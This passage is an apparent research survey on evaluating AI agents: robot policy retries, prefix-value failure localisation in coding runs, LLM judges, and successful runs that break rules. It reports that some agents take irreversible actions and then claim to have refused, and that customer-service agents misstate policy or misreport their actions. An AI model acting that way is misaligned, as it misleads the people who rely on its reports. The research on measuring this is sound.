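Researchers tested how agents handle a lost confirmation on 12 office workflows, mostly with two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of runs without a fault. In the runs they could complete, they succeeded 46.7% of the time when the confirmation got lost. When the software around the agent repeated the failed call, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second payment. In a wire-transfer task, repeating the call succeeded 65% of the time, and success rose to 100% when each request carried an identifier that let the server recognize a repeat.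 The improvement came from the server, which made the repeated call harmless, and the model had not become better at recovering.

Some agents also recognize the problem only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. These agents could not undo the action however many steps they had left.

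For work like this, a success rate from tasks that leave room for repairs is a poor guide, as it was for agent B in the ten-step example. One simple check is to repeat the evaluation with barely enough steps to finish without mistakes. If the agent's lead disappears, it may have depended on repairs, but the agent may also just be used to having more steps. Sampling both models from the same saved states, as Zhu and colleagues did, can better distinguish these explanations if someone can tell which action was right.

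## Robot control: retrying the whole episode or changing one decision

In a simulator, researchers can find out which action was right by restoring a saved state, trying each candidate action from there and seeing how the run ends. This tests whether one different choice would have been enough for the run to succeed. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this method with a robot policy in *Beyond Visual Quality*. They also repeated whole runs from the start, which tests whether another attempt can succeed.

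Cosmos Policy controls a simulated robot in RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks such as opening a door or turning off a stove. At each decision, it generates a sequence of 32 small movements, an image of what the camera should show afterwards, and an estimate, called a value, of how well the task will go from there. The robot carries out the first 16 movements before the policy decides again. Each generation starts from random noise, so changing the random seed changes the movements somewhat.

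### Sixteen attempts at every scene

Yuan and colleagues set up 30 fixed scenes for each of 24 tasks and ran the policy on every scene with 16 seeds, for a total of 11,520 runs. The table shows the overall result and the results for five of the tasks.

| Task | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 tasks | 64.3% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Set up a coffee mug | 20.0% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Turn off a faucet | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |
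| Turn off a stove | 10.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Retrying helped a lot on the coffee mug task but not at all on the cabinet task, where the policy solved 19 scenes in the first run and failed the other 11 in all 16 runs. Across all tasks, 163 of the 720 scenes were still unsolved after 16 runs.

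As with search agents, the pass@n curve doesn't show which decisions determined the outcome. If a run contains one choice that goes well 20% of the time, and everything else always works, pass@16 is 1 − 0.8^16, or 97%. The curve can therefore rise steeply even when nearly every decision in a run is irrelevant to the outcome.

### Sixteen actions from the same state

For the second experiment, Yuan and colleagues chose four tasks: opening a door, closing a door, moving an object from the counter to the sink, and turning off a stove. They recorded three runs of each task and saved the state at each of the first four decisions, which gave 48 states. The policy generated 16 candidate actions for each state. For every candidate, they restored the state, carried out its 16 movements and let the same policy finish the run with the same series of seeds.

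Picking a candidate at random led to success 68.9% of the time. An oracle that knows all the outcomes would succeed 79.2% of the time. The whole difference comes from six states. In 32 of the others all 16 candidates succeeded, and in the remaining ten all 16 failed, so no method of choosing among them could have changed the result. If N is the number of states, M the set of states with both outcomes and qₜ the share of candidates that succeed at state t, the oracle's advantage over a random choice is

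H = (1/N) Σ (1 − qₜ), summed over the states in M.

In the six mixed states, two to four of the 16 candidates succeeded, an average of 17.7%. This gives 6 × (1 − 0.177) / 48, or 10.3 percentage points.

The choices that mattered were thus concentrated in few states, but the 10.3-point advantage is a shaky estimate. Five of the six mixed states come from the stove task, and four of those from a single run. Without that run, the advantage falls to 4.0 points. The 10.3 points also exceed the gain from whole-run retries on the same four tasks, which raised success by 8.3 points, from 63.3% to 71.7%, even though a retry can change every decision and the oracle changes only one. This is most likely because 12 recorded runs are too few to represent these tasks. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if every decision were chosen well, since each test changed only one choice and then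 returned to the ordinary policy.

Some of the ten states with 16 failures might also have had a success if more candidates had been tried. Three states had both outcomes after the first four candidates, and six did after all 16. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 17%.

A different kind of action might also have worked. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restored states from 66 failed runs of another robot policy. By a cautious estimate, 14 of these runs contained a state from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued. Adding a scripted maneuver, in which the robot pauses, lets go of anything it is holding and pulls its arm back, raised the number to 34. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on which actions are available, and Yuan and colleagues tested only actions that Cosmos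 Policy proposed.

### How much of the difference is luck

Yuan and colleagues ran only one continuation for each candidate in the 48 states, so they had to estimate each candidate's prefix value, a probability, from a single success or failure. A mediocre action can succeed because the later noise happened to be favorable, and choosing it then counts as a success for the oracle.

*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also used Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa, testing eight candidates at each of 263 states from four tasks, with two continuations per candidate. In 82% of the states, every continuation of every candidate ended the same way, which is close to the 42 out of 48 (87.5%) that Yuan and colleagues found.

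In the other 48 states, the results varied, but often without favoring a particular action. Only 20 of them had one candidate that succeeded twice and another that failed twice. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the outcomes among the candidates, about 15 states still had such a pair on average, so chance may explain all but about five of the 20.

Choosing the best candidate in hindsight beat a random choice by 7.1 points. But when the choice was based on one continuation and success was measured on the other, the advantage was 1.4 points, and the uncertainty range over episodes included zero. The 10.3 points in Yuan and colleagues' experiment are also a hindsight figure, so the real benefit of choosing better at one of those states is probably much smaller. Two continuations are very few, and neither study gives a firm figure for that benefit.

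### Different movements with the same result

Nearly identical candidates would be expected to have the same outcomes, so Yuan and colleagues tried to make them more varied by picking the most widely spread candidates from a pool of 32 at each state. With four candidates per state, the average distance between movements rose by about a third, but the oracle's success rate stayed at 72.9%. With eight, it stayed at 77.1%. A random choice succeeded slightly less often in both cases, so the oracle's advantage over it grew only because the average candidate was worse.

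This test can't rule out that a more varied policy would help, because Cosmos Policy's candidates for a single decision are very similar. Their spread is 1.6% of the spread across all decisions, and changing the sampling settings barely increased it. But Liu and colleagues found no sign that states with more varied candidates had more varied outcomes.

The numerical distance between two actions is a poor guide to whether they are different choices. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes a robot policy tested with pairs of different memories of earlier events. In one task, the robot's movements differed in all 24 pairs, but the policy never changed which of its two options it chose.

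### Recognizing the better action

A working robot has to choose before it sees the result, so it can't use an oracle. Yuan and colleagues tested three scores that could take the oracle's place. The first was the policy's own value, and the second was the similarity between the current camera image and the predicted one. The third was a vision-language model's estimate, based on both images, of the probability that the task was more complete in the predicted one.

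Because the first four decisions may be unusual, they then repeated the test on states from throughout a run. They drew one decision at random from each of 16 new runs per task, which gave 64 states, and had the robot carry out all 32 movements before deciding again. The predicted image shows the scene after 32 movements, so in this version it showed the same moment at which the tested action ended.

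| | First four decisions | Decisions from the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| States where all candidates succeeded | 32 | 25 |
| States where all candidates failed | 10 | 26 |
| States with both outcomes | 6 | 13 |
| Success with a random choice | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Success with the policy's own value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Success with image similarity | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Success with the vision-language model | 66.7% | 50.0% |
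| Success with the oracle | 79.2% | 59.4% |

In the six mixed states of the first test, image similarity picked a successful candidate once, and the other two scores never did. This is only weak evidence against the scores, because choosing at random would also fail to pick a successful candidate in all six states about 31% of the time.

The 13 mixed states in the second test come from all four tasks, so the concentration in the stove task was partly an accident of the first sample. Successful actions were also easier to find than in the first test, since 55% of the candidates in these states succeeded. Choosing by the policy's own value found a successful action in eight of the 13 states, compared with seven for the other scores and an average of 7.1 for random choice. Mixed states made up 20% of this sample, up from 12.5% in the first, but we can't tell whether later decisions matter more,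 because the number of movements per decision also changed.

The scores did little better in complete runs. Yuan and colleagues tested 17 scores for choosing among four candidates at every decision, with 50 runs of each of the 24 tasks (100 for the policy's own value). Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate. One difficulty is that the predicted images for a given decision differed by only 0.6% per pixel on average. Yuan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the images lacked the necessary evidence or the scores failed to capture it, because they had not saved images of what happened after each action.

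A robot that has to pick its action in advance may therefore be unable to achieve a gain in pass@n. Retrying requires a much simpler judgment, since a camera image usually shows at the end whether the stove is off, but someone must also be able to reset the scene.

### Selectors that do help

Two other papers report small gains with the same policy and simulator. Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, checked whether the predicted images from two cameras fit together as one three-dimensional scene. Choosing the most consistent of eight candidates raised success from 66.3% to 68.4%, while choosing by the policy's own value gave 66.1%. Sixteen candidates were no better than eight. With more candidates, the share of choices made among nearly identical images for no visible reason rose from 12% to 32%. Ruan, Hsiao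 and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, chose the candidate whose predicted future agreed best with the others, which raised success from 66.6% to 67.3%.

*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from combining three scores, one of which tests whether the movements match the predicted images. With a different model, success on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 24%, but with only 50 runs per method (3 and 12 successes). On a larger benchmark with 2,000 runs per method, it rose from 75.1% to 78.3%.

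A plausible cause of the weak results for Cosmos Policy's own value is that Yuan and colleagues tested the released version, which had no extra training on the model's own runs. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, reports that demonstrations alone are not enough to train it for planning, because they show almost only successes. The developers trained it further on its own runs, including failures, and planning then improved scores on two difficult tasks with real robots by 12.5 points.

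In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small selector on 100 of a policy's own runs per task, labelled only as successes or failures. In simulation, the success rate was 82.3% when the selector chose between two candidate actions at every decision, compared with 77.5% when the choice was random. On three tasks with a real robot, the success rate rose from 44.7% without the selector to 67.3% with it.

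However, training a score on a policy's own runs doesn't guarantee that it will judge single actions well. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained similar scores and tested them against 16 continuations of each candidate action, which measure an action far better than one or two would. Given two candidates from the same state, the scores ranked the better one higher only 52% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A selector with this small an advantage might still be useful over dozens of decisions in a run, but it would miss most of the oracle's gain at any one state.

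Concentrating on the few decisions that matter can also help. In *RetraQ*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with a real robot that inserts a plug. Its policy often gets most of the way and then misaligns the plug. They repeatedly brought the robot to the same critical points, varied its next movements and recorded which variants led to success. They then trained a score on these comparisons and used it to adjust the movements at those points only, while the original policy controlled the rest of the run. The success rate rose from 55.0% to 76.7%.

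## Failed runs restarted from each of their steps

Researchers can return a coding agent to an earlier step, as they can a simulated robot, because its work consists of files and recorded commands. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the state after many of the steps in failed coding runs and had the same agent try to finish the task several times from each state. Yuan and colleagues had compared different actions at a few saved states, whereas Shen and colleagues tracked the agent's chance of success through the whole run to find where success became unlikely.

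### How the losses add up

In their notation, the prefix value of a history hₜ is

V(hₜ) = Pr(success | hₜ, B − t steps left),

where B is the interaction budget and t is the number of steps taken so far. Before the first step, V(h₀) is the agent's success rate on the task, p. After the last step of a failed run, the value is 0. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

The losses over a run add up to the first value minus the last, because every value in between is added once and subtracted once. For a failed run, this sum is p, so dividing a step's loss by p gives that step's share of the failure.

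Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and one of its runs fails after five steps:

| Step | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix value after the step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Loss at the step | | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Share of the failure | | 0% | −20% | 80% | 0% | 40% |

The losses add up to 0.50 and the shares to 100%. Step 2 improved the agent's chances, so its loss is negative. Step 3 has the largest loss, which makes it the *decisive step*, but the agent still had a one-in-five chance of succeeding until step 5.

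One of the real runs dealt with a spacing bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. At step 5 the agent read the code for the part of the figure with the bug, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that a different class must control the spacing and searched for it, and all 32 continuations from there failed. The search command changed nothing in the project, and Shen and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the agent's wrong idea about which class controlled the spacing.

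### Rebuilding a run and searching for the drop

To rebuild the state at a given step, they started a fresh copy of the task's software environment and reran the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. The agent then received the recorded conversation up to that step and continued with a new random seed and the steps it had left.

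The search for the decisive step went from coarse to fine:

1. They ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where the success rates at two neighboring points differed by at least 0.25, they tested the midpoint and kept halving the interval with the larger drop until it lay between consecutive steps. They did this for up to three drops per run.
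3. They raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
4. They looked for the *point of no return*, the first step from which the agent's chance is below 15% with 95% confidence. No success in 24 continuations is enough, because the upper limit is then 10%. A single success raises it to 19%.

Each curve took 331 continuations on average, 55 of which served only to test the judges described below. The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations in total, while the initial evaluation of the agent took 1,200 runs. Even so, when Shen and colleagues simulated their search on curves with a known largest drop, it found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Leaving out the third stage roughly halved the number of continuations but reduced the rate of finding the right step to 16%.

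An agent can also still recover after the reported point of no return. By definition, its chance of success must stay low at every later step, but the search checks only one. In a run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the search placed the point at step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The recorded run had apparently recovered in a way that the continuations from step 76 missed, although it later failed.

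### Where 47 failed runs lost their chances

The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B in a minimal scaffold, with a budget of 100 steps and a temperature of 0.7. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of its runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never. (Shen and colleagues list a pass@8 of 51%, but that is the share of tasks solved in all eight runs, which is pass^8. The agent solved 81% of the tasks at least once.)

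They took failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, where the agent had a reasonable chance of success that it could lose during the run. They selected 64 runs and could replay 47. In the other 17, a command usually printed something that changed each time, such as a random name. They dropped these runs because a different state would have meant a different history.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the drop in the agent's chance of success, measured on a smoothed version of the curve. In the other 30, the chance fell more gradually. In a run on the algebra library SymPy, for example, 6 of 8 continuations succeeded after step 5 and 20 of 32 after step 7, and the agent reached the point of no return at step 28.

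Some of the sudden losses were small. Four of the 17 runs started with an estimated chance of success of 12% or less, so the step that "decided" them lowered that chance by only a few percentage points.

The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Reads, such as opening or searching a file, made up 81% of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps, so a read was only slightly more likely to be decisive than the average step. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, which fits the idea that the agent usually goes wrong in its diagnosis and writes the faulty code later. The method often misses the exact step, so these figures are better evidence of when runs go wrong than of which command was responsible.

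A second agent, Qwen3.5-9B, had similar results. It succeeded in 34% of its runs. In 60 failed runs, the loss was sudden in 20 and gradual in 40, and the decisive step typically came 27% of the way through. But 58% of its continuations ran out of steps, compared with 31% for the first agent. When Shen and colleagues gave the continuations the full 100 steps in ten of these runs, the decisive step moved later in all ten. For the first agent, it moved in four of ten. Some of the losses therefore came from the shrinking step budget, and an agent with more steps would have recovered.

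### Mistakes that leave no drop

A prefix value curve compares each action with what the same agent usually does at that point, so it can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. Suppose an agent has to choose between two files. It succeeds with probability 0.9 after opening the right one and 0.1 after opening the wrong one, and it opens the wrong one with probability w. When it does so, the loss is

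Δ = (1 − w)(0.9 − 0.1).

The decision is equally bad however often the agent makes it, but the loss shrinks as the mistake becomes more common, because the value before the step already accounts for how often the agent makes it. The loss is 0.72 if the agent rarely makes the mistake (w = 0.1), 0.08 if it usually does (w = 0.9), and zero if it always does.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a real habit of this kind in search agents whose search tool had stopped working. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had judged five results in a row useless. When the researchers made it answer then, it was right on 114 of the questions. Left alone, it kept searching and answered only one. Restarting the agent just before and just after one of those extra searches would show almost no drop in its success rate, because the agent restarted before the search would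 nearly always search again. Finding such a mistake requires trying an action that the agent doesn't choose.

A drop in the curve thus depends on both the consequence of an action and how unusual the action was for that agent. The drop is useful for deciding whether to restart a run, but it's a poor measure of decision quality, which matters when we use the curves to grade other judgments.

### Judges that mark the first mistake

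Having a language model read the transcript to find a bad step takes much less compute than restarting the run from each step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a rubric for this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Under the rubric, an error is a thought or action that commits the agent to something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from a solution. Reading a file doesn't count, though a wrong conclusion drawn from it can. Two people who applied the rubric to real agent runs agreed fairly well on the first error, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the best of six language models picked the same step as the people in fewer than a third of the runs.

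Shen and colleagues gave the same rubric to four OpenAI models and compared the models' answers with the curves. They ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each marked step. They also mixed in ten successful runs without telling the judges. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator labelled a smaller set. For these two, the counts of steps without a drop include only the marked steps that already had enough continuations.

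| Judge | Failed runs with no mistake found | Marked steps where the chance of success didn't fall | Successful runs with a mistake marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 7 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

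The chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps that the four OpenAI judges marked, and only 7 of their 162 marks were on the decisive step. In the second agent's runs, the chance didn't fall at 63% of the marked steps. In the matplotlib run, the agent had lost the task at step 6, but three judges marked step 17, where it first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 marked step 49, a test that passed.

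Some of the marks counted in the 66% may still be right, either because the step was a bad decision that the agent nearly always makes or because it caused a loss too small to detect. If a step lowers the chance of success from 40% to 30%, 16 continuations from before the step and 16 from after it will show no drop about a third of the time. The marks were also better than chance. On average, 16% of a run's total loss lay within one step of the GPT-6 judges' marks, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step and 14% for the human annotator's marks.

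The 43 marks that the judges placed after the point of no return are harder to defend. If the agent already had almost no chance of succeeding, the marked step can't have caused the failure.

The GPT-6 judges' marks on successful runs are ambiguous. The prompt asked for errors that contribute to a wrong outcome, which a successful run doesn't have, so by that standard the judges were wrong in eight of ten cases. But a successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later repaired, as most of agent B's successes do in the ten-step example. Shen and colleagues write that no drop exists in these runs, but they couldn't know this because they never restarted them.

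When a model scores an agent's steps by reading them, the result depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer on only 21 of 57 runs. The two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52, but they share the same tendencies, so that is closer to asking one judge twice. Such a score may give some indication of how reasonable the steps look, but it needs to be compared with people's ratings to check whether it measures quality, and with restart results to check whether it measures the steps' consequences.

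Judges can still help choose among an agent's finished runs without finding the cause of a failure, because they only need to recognize that one transcript looks sounder than another. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human labels and used it to choose among several runs. This raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2% and on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%.

### Restarting instead of continuing

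If an agent's chance of success has fallen sharply, it may do better to start over with the steps it has left. Shen and colleagues define the *restart point* as the first step at which starting over would give a chance of success at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the steps the judges marked would lower it by 3 to 8 points.

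This comparison is unfair to the judges. There are curves only for failed runs, so the calculation assumes that the rule based on the curves never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, while such interruptions do lower the judges' results. On the failed runs alone, restarting at GPT-6.1 Sol's marks would succeed 32% of the time, compared with 29% at the measured restart points. Restarting every failed run at step 10 would succeed 37% of the time. So the difficult part is deciding which runs to leave alone, and the calculation doesn't test the curve-based rule on that. The older judges, by contrast, mark steps so late that a fresh run has little time left, and restarting at their marks would succeed only 12% to 16% of the time.

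Shen and colleagues then tested their restart points with real runs. For each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, they started eight new runs from that point with the remaining budget. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

In 13 of the 30 cases, however, the restart point was before the first step, where restarting and continuing are the same. The apparent advantage in those cases came from chance differences between two estimates of the same success rate. It disappeared in the new runs, which succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 cases, the new runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. The gain from real restarts was therefore larger than the overall figure, although the selection favored steps where the estimate for continuing happened to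 be low. A working agent would also need an estimate that takes much less compute than running dozens of continuations per step.

### Ten diagnoses from the same history

Restarting an agent from one saved history can also measure how stable a single decision is. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) did this with AgentClinic, a benchmark in which a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. The study removed the final diagnosis from finished interviews and had the same model make a new one ten times. With 20 cases and ten interviews per case, this produced 2,000 new diagnoses per model.

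| Model | Histories where all ten diagnoses were right or all ten wrong | Histories where between 20% and 80% were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For the first three models, 17% to 34% of the histories led to a real mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, even though the patient's answers and test results were identical each time. Because only the diagnosis remained, the share of right diagnoses is the prefix value. A failed run from one of these histories may contain no earlier mistake, because the model could have gathered the right evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion by chance.

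The test can miss instability because it counts ten different wrong diagnoses as the same result. It also covers only cases that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the percentages would probably be lower across all patients. GPT-5.6-Terra's results suggest that this kind of instability depends on the model and isn't fixed by the task.

Shen and colleagues' continuations contain similar information about coding agents. They include at least eight next actions by the same agent from each tested history, and comparing those actions would show how often the agent repeats a decision. Shen and colleagues report only whether the continuations succeeded.

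### Failures and successes without a curve

The initial evaluation of Qwen3.6-27B produced 380 failed runs, but only 84 came from the 21 tasks that Shen and colleagues studied. Another 280 came from tasks that the agent solved once or never. On those tasks the prefix value starts close to zero, so it can barely fall even when the agent makes an obvious mistake. The 47 curves come from 18 tasks, so the finding that runs go wrong early applies to a fairly small group of failures.

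The replay requirement narrows the group further. Runs that had used up all 100 steps are overrepresented because 90% of them could be replayed, compared with 60% of the longer runs in which the agent had submitted a solution. The method also needs an environment that someone can rebuild exactly, which is usually possible for a project in a container but not for a live website or a bank account that has already sent a payment.

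The 77 tasks that the agent always solved provided three quarters of its successful runs but no curves, because they had no failed runs to restart. The same method would work on successful runs, where a drop in the curve followed by a rise would reveal a mistake and its repair. Without such curves, we can't tell whether the agent solved these tasks cleanly or made many mistakes and repaired them.

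## Runs that pass with weak or rule-breaking steps

Researchers can look for mistakes in a successful run without restarting it, by comparing its steps with those of other successful runs or with written rules. One large study did this for coding agents and another for customer service agents. In both, many passing runs did not meet the study's standard for good work.

### Scoring a coding run against other passes

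*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its program first sorts every step into one of four types: exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing source code), verification (running tests or checking an edit) and orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The type depends on the agent's earlier steps as well as the tool it uses. For example, reading a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file.

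The program then merges five other passing runs of the same task into a branching map. Equivalent steps, such as the same search made with two different commands, become one point on the map, and the map branches where the runs took different approaches. Each run gets a score from 0 to 100:

q = 25·coverage + 25·coherence + 18·types + 12·sequence + 10·alignment + 10·success

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of the best-matching path that the run also followed. Coherence is high if the agent moves forward from reading to editing to testing, and low if it goes back or repeats failed attempts. The next three terms compare the run with the map on the types of steps, the sequence of those types, and the order of the individual steps. The last term is 1 for every run that passes.

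Sahoo and colleagues call a pass ideal if it scores at least 70, solid if it scores from 47 to 70, and lucky if it scores below 47. They found 229 ideal passes (20.2%), 785 solid ones (69.1%) and 122 lucky ones (10.7%).

The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot test, in which a score of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. A lucky pass is therefore roughly a successful run whose steps look like those of a failed one. But the pilot test used a different score, with other weights and no points for success, so both the cutoff and the 10.7% are somewhat arbitrary. Other definitions give very different figures. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found at least one deviation or loop in 51% of 1,294 successful runs.

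### Five kinds of lucky pass

The program also sorts the lucky passes into five kinds.

| Kind | Runs | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts or going in circles |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Few of the edits that other passing runs made |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps and no test |
| Different but valid | 15 | None of the other patterns |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused run |

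In one of the brute-force runs, GPT-5.2-Codex worked on a faulty warning in matplotlib. It first searched the wrong directory. It then found the right one, read the code, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, made a single edit, and ran the script and some further tests. The program counted 12 of the 18 steps as wasted. Someone reading the run might instead see an early mistake, a recovery and a properly tested fix.

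Some lucky passes may come from faulty tests. On a task about an encoding bug in requests, a Python library for sending web requests, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching, also without an edit. Both runs passed. If the records are complete, the tests accepted unrepaired code, so the passes reflect the quality of the tests more than that of the agents' work. This task produced 16 of the 122 lucky passes.

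Sahoo and colleagues similarly say that the incomplete fixes pass because the tests don't cover the missing parts. This is plausible, but they identify the 41 fixes by their small overlap with other solutions and report no stricter tests of them, so some may be complete but different from the other solutions.

### How the rankings change

| Model | Success rate | Average score of its passes | Lucky share of its passes |
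|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

Ranking the models by score instead of success rate changes every model's position. GPT-4o rises from eighth to third, while Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth and GPT-4.1 from fifth to eighth. The ranking by score stays the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o's rise isn't due to solving only the easier tasks.

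The kinds of lucky pass also differ between models. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified passes, and GPT-4.1 produced all five passes with excessive exploration. In one of these five, which used 2.6 million tokens, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix to Django at step 6 and passed the tests at step 43, then searched the project for another 57 steps.

### Unusual routes that are valid

A score based on other passing runs may penalize an agent that finds a good route of its own. Sahoo and colleagues answer that coherence limits this penalty. About 53% of the passes overlapped little with the map but were orderly, and these typically scored between 55 and 72, well above the lucky range. Excluding the 15 passes labelled "different but valid" lowers the lucky share only from 10.7% to 9.4% and doesn't change how the models rank by that share.

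This answers only part of the objection. Of the 90 points that depend on the process, 65 measure resemblance to other passing runs. A run also counts as "different but valid" only if it fits none of the other categories, so an original solution with a few repeated commands may be classified as "brute force". The coherence measure is biased too, because it treats going from testing back to reading as a step backwards, even though a programmer should often do that after a failed test.

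Comparing runs of the same task avoids mistaking the task's difficulty for poor work by the agent, which is a risk with the path counts in Mehta's search study. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which controlling for task difficulty largely reversed the link between long runs and failure.

For some kinds of work, a written rule can determine whether a detour is acceptable. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of automated checks for agents, gives the example of an agent that searches a product catalog before looking up a product, although the rules allow only the direct lookup. The agent may still return a correct product description.

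### Successes that break the rules

Customer-service agents usually have such rules. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. They assessed each run on utility (whether it succeeded), efficiency (how much time, text and tool use it took), interaction quality (how well the agent served the customer) and procedural integrity (whether the agent's actions and statements were proper).

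From the last two axes they take six yes-or-no conditions, called gates:

- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are true.
- What it says it has done matches what it did.
- The data it reports match what the tools returned.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers the customer's questions.

A successful run that fails any gate is a *corrupt success*. The gated success rate counts only runs that succeed and pass all six gates. GPT-5 read and judged every transcript. In the table, each arrow points from the ordinary figure to the gated one.

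| Tasks and model | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 58% → 24% | 92% → 87% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi | 61% → 27% | 31% → 4% | 83% → 56% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% → 16% | 46% → 3% | 84% → 36% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% → 44% | 44% → 18% | 74% → 68% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% → 30% | 28% → 6% | 62% → 52% | 38% |
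| Airline, Mistral | 40% → 9% | 18% → 2% | 62% → 22% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi, but a lower one once the gates are applied. GPT-5 leads throughout, but the share of retail tasks it completes without a violation in all four runs is only 24%.

Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. Few of these marks were therefore wrong, but this doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its lead may be partly due to leniency.

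The gates treat all violations alike, whether the agent leaves a question unanswered or charges the wrong amount, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting them by risk in future. Some violations also come from the simulated customer, which sometimes confirms a booking and ends the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no chance to act. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator when this happens to GPT-5, but in two similar examples they blame Mistral. (Both of Mistral's runs contained other violations too.)

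### How a correct result can hide a bad step

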